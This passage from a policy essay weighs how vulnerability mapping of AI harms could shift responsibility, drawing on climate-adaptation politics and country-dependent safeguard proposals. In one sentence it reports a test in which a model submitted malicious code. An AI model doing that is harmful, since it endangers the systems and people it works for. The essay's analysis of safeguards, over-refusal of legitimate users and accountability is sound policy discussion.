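Some critics of vulnerability research dislike the label because it makes people look weak. There is also a political objection. A vulnerability map shows what the people who would be harmed lack, such as savings, backups or good government. Officials then try to supply what is missing, for example by retraining clerks and teaching hospitals about passwords. As these programmes grow, the problem seems to be under control, and whoever produces the hazard faces less pressure to change. If this is right, a careful study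 of who AI would harm could help the companies that build it.

The argument starts from the claim that vulnerability maps locate the deficit in the people harmed. The IPCC's current definition of vulnerability as an internal characteristic encourages this view. But an assessor can also ask who caused the deficit, as root-cause researchers do, or rate responsibility separately, as the Delphi study did. Its experts rated the public as highly vulnerable but still assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments. The risk of misplacing responsibility is greater when a study describes only the people harmed. For example, the indicators that Gandhi and colleagues suggested for countries include hospital beds and trained responders, but not how carefully AI companies test their models.

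The next claim is that remedies should go where the deficit is. In climate politics, the money should be spent there, but the convention says others should provide it. A sea wall has to stand in the Maldives even if Germany pays for it. Füssel found that the countries with the lowest emissions per person generally had the highest social vulnerability, which helps explain why vulnerability could become grounds for demanding payment. So far the demand has mostly failed. Climate Funds Update reports that developing countries still mostly pay for their losses themselves, partly by taking on more debt. When contributions are voluntary, the people harmed bear the costs unless someone else chooses to pay.

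The last claim, that pressure on the source weakens, is an old worry about adaptation. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), Al Gore called it a kind of laziness to believe that people could adapt to almost anything. Many environmentalists feared that talk of sea walls would give governments an excuse to keep burning coal. In *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. and colleagues replied that emission cuts would take decades to make much difference to the climate, and that people needed protection in the meantime.

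Vulnerable countries have often increased the pressure on emitters. In 2009 President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives founded the Climate Vulnerable Forum, whose members adopted the label "vulnerable" to press for action. The humanitarian research organisation DARA (2010) describes the forum as a partnership of leaders who want a firm and urgent solution to the climate crisis. Small island states also campaigned successfully for the Paris Agreement to include the 1.5°C goal. They would have struggled to argue for it without describing what a warmer world would do to them.

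Cutting emissions and helping people adapt can still compete in a negotiation, as they did in Antalya. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) confirms that the talks ended without their main political agreement. According to Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for Third World Network, the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries thought the draft already gave too much weight to emission cuts and too little to finance, including money for adaptation. But this was a dispute over a text, and it does not show that helping people adapt leads anyone to emit more.

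A map of vulnerability can easily shift the burden if nobody is obliged to pay, though it does not have to. That is a bad sign for AI. Saeri and colleagues point out that the public is also the most vulnerable party in aviation and nuclear power, while engineers and regulators are responsible for safety. Compulsory standards, inspections and liability give the responsible parties there a reason to act. For AI, they write, comparable mechanisms are "nascent or absent", and a developer that slows down for safety falls behind its competitors.

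Responsibility for harm is easier to assign in AI than in climate change because there are few leading developers. Investigators could identify which model had submitted malicious code in the AISI test, whereas nobody can trace a flood to one power station. A record of who a particular model harmed is therefore easier to use against its maker. Responsibility is harder to assign when criminals use a downloaded copy, and harder still for gradual changes such as the loss of entry-level jobs, to which many developers and thousands of employers contribute.

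### Safeguards that depend on the country

Gandhi and colleagues propose that models be more cautious in countries with weak cyber defences, and suggest that the same model's hacking abilities might be a lower priority in a resilient country. The proposal seems at first to answer the burden-shifting objection, because the developer has to provide the remedy even though the map shows the deficit in the country.

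If a developer relaxes its safeguards as a country becomes more resilient, it can cancel out the benefit of that country's spending on defence. Suppose a developer accepts ten successful AI-assisted attacks a year in each country. In one country half of all attacks succeed, so the developer needs safeguards strict enough to limit attempts to 20 a year. The government then pays for better defences, and only a quarter of attacks succeed. If the developer relaxes its safeguards until there are 40 attempts a year, ten attacks still succeed. Taxpayers have then paid for defences that let the developer loosen its safeguards but leave the country no safer.

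Stricter safeguards in a country with weak defences also do harm. Suppose 1,000 people there ask a model for help with hacking techniques each month, of whom 990 are students or technicians testing their own systems and 10 are criminals. A filter that refuses 80% of the criminals and 30% of the students and technicians turns away 8 criminals and 297 students and technicians. The criminals can pretend to be in another country or download a different model, while some of the students and technicians may give up. The country's defences then improve more slowly, which keeps its score low and its filter strict.

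A common minimum of safeguards would remove the worst of these effects. Developers would apply it in every country, however resilient, and add to it where defences were weak. They could also give verified hospital technicians fuller access. Developers would then have no reason to treat a high resilience score as permission to be careless, but they would still need to decide how much extra caution a low score required. Patients and technicians in the low-scoring country would have the most to lose from that decision, and they have no part in it under the current proposal.

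### Letting affected people draw the map

In *Troubling taxonomies in GenAI evaluation* (2024), Berman, Cooper and colleagues criticised attempts to list every way in which generative AI might affect society. According to Gandhi and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that such lists make harms look separate and comparable, invite people to trade one against another, and leave developers to decide which harms matter. Berman and colleagues wanted affected communities to lead these decisions because weighing harms is a matter of values. Gandhi and colleagues accept much of this and say that their own framework should cover risks chosen with the help of affected communities.

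The Delphi study shows why the choice of categories matters. Its severity scale puts a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and a worldwide collapse of democracy on the same level. Saeri and colleagues admit that these may not be equivalent and that any such scale involves difficult judgements. Of the 211 experts who applied the scale and whose region the study reports, 167 were in North America or Europe, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. They may well have judged correctly, but people in Lagos might have worried about different things.

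A category can also be missing. The study asked about harm to AI systems themselves, but all seven kinds of actor were human roles or institutions, so the experts had no consistent way to answer. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat the low scores as a sign that the issue is unimportant. Surveys also lack suitable categories for people their designers overlook. The Dutch parents would probably have asked for a measure of how long it takes to get an explanation from an official, which an expert might never have thought to include.

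Participation has its own difficulties. Some people, such as rejected job applicants, may not know that AI affected them. Others know but can't spare the time. A translator who is losing clients may not want to spend three evenings in a workshop on the future of translation, and if she isn't paid, the mapping gives more work to the people harmed. A company could also hold the workshops and change nothing.

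Affected people also disagree with one another. The loss and damage fund's reserved share pleased small islands and the poorest countries more than it pleased other developing countries, though all of them can describe themselves as vulnerable. With AI, a patient may want a hospital to use a diagnostic program that a radiologist fears. Someone has to decide between them, and a meeting of volunteers does not obviously have a better right to do so than an elected government.

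A global loss of control over AI would affect everyone alive, and nobody, including the experts, can describe the harm from experience. The public could still say how much risk it would accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI. That seems a better question for citizens than the probability of disaster, and technical experts have no special right to answer it for them.

Helping to assess vulnerability is also worth less without a say over funding. Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on the loss and damage fund's board, so they have considerable influence over which losses it covers, but they cannot make anybody contribute. Communities that helped to identify the harms of AI would be in much the same position unless a law required developers to act on the communities' findings.
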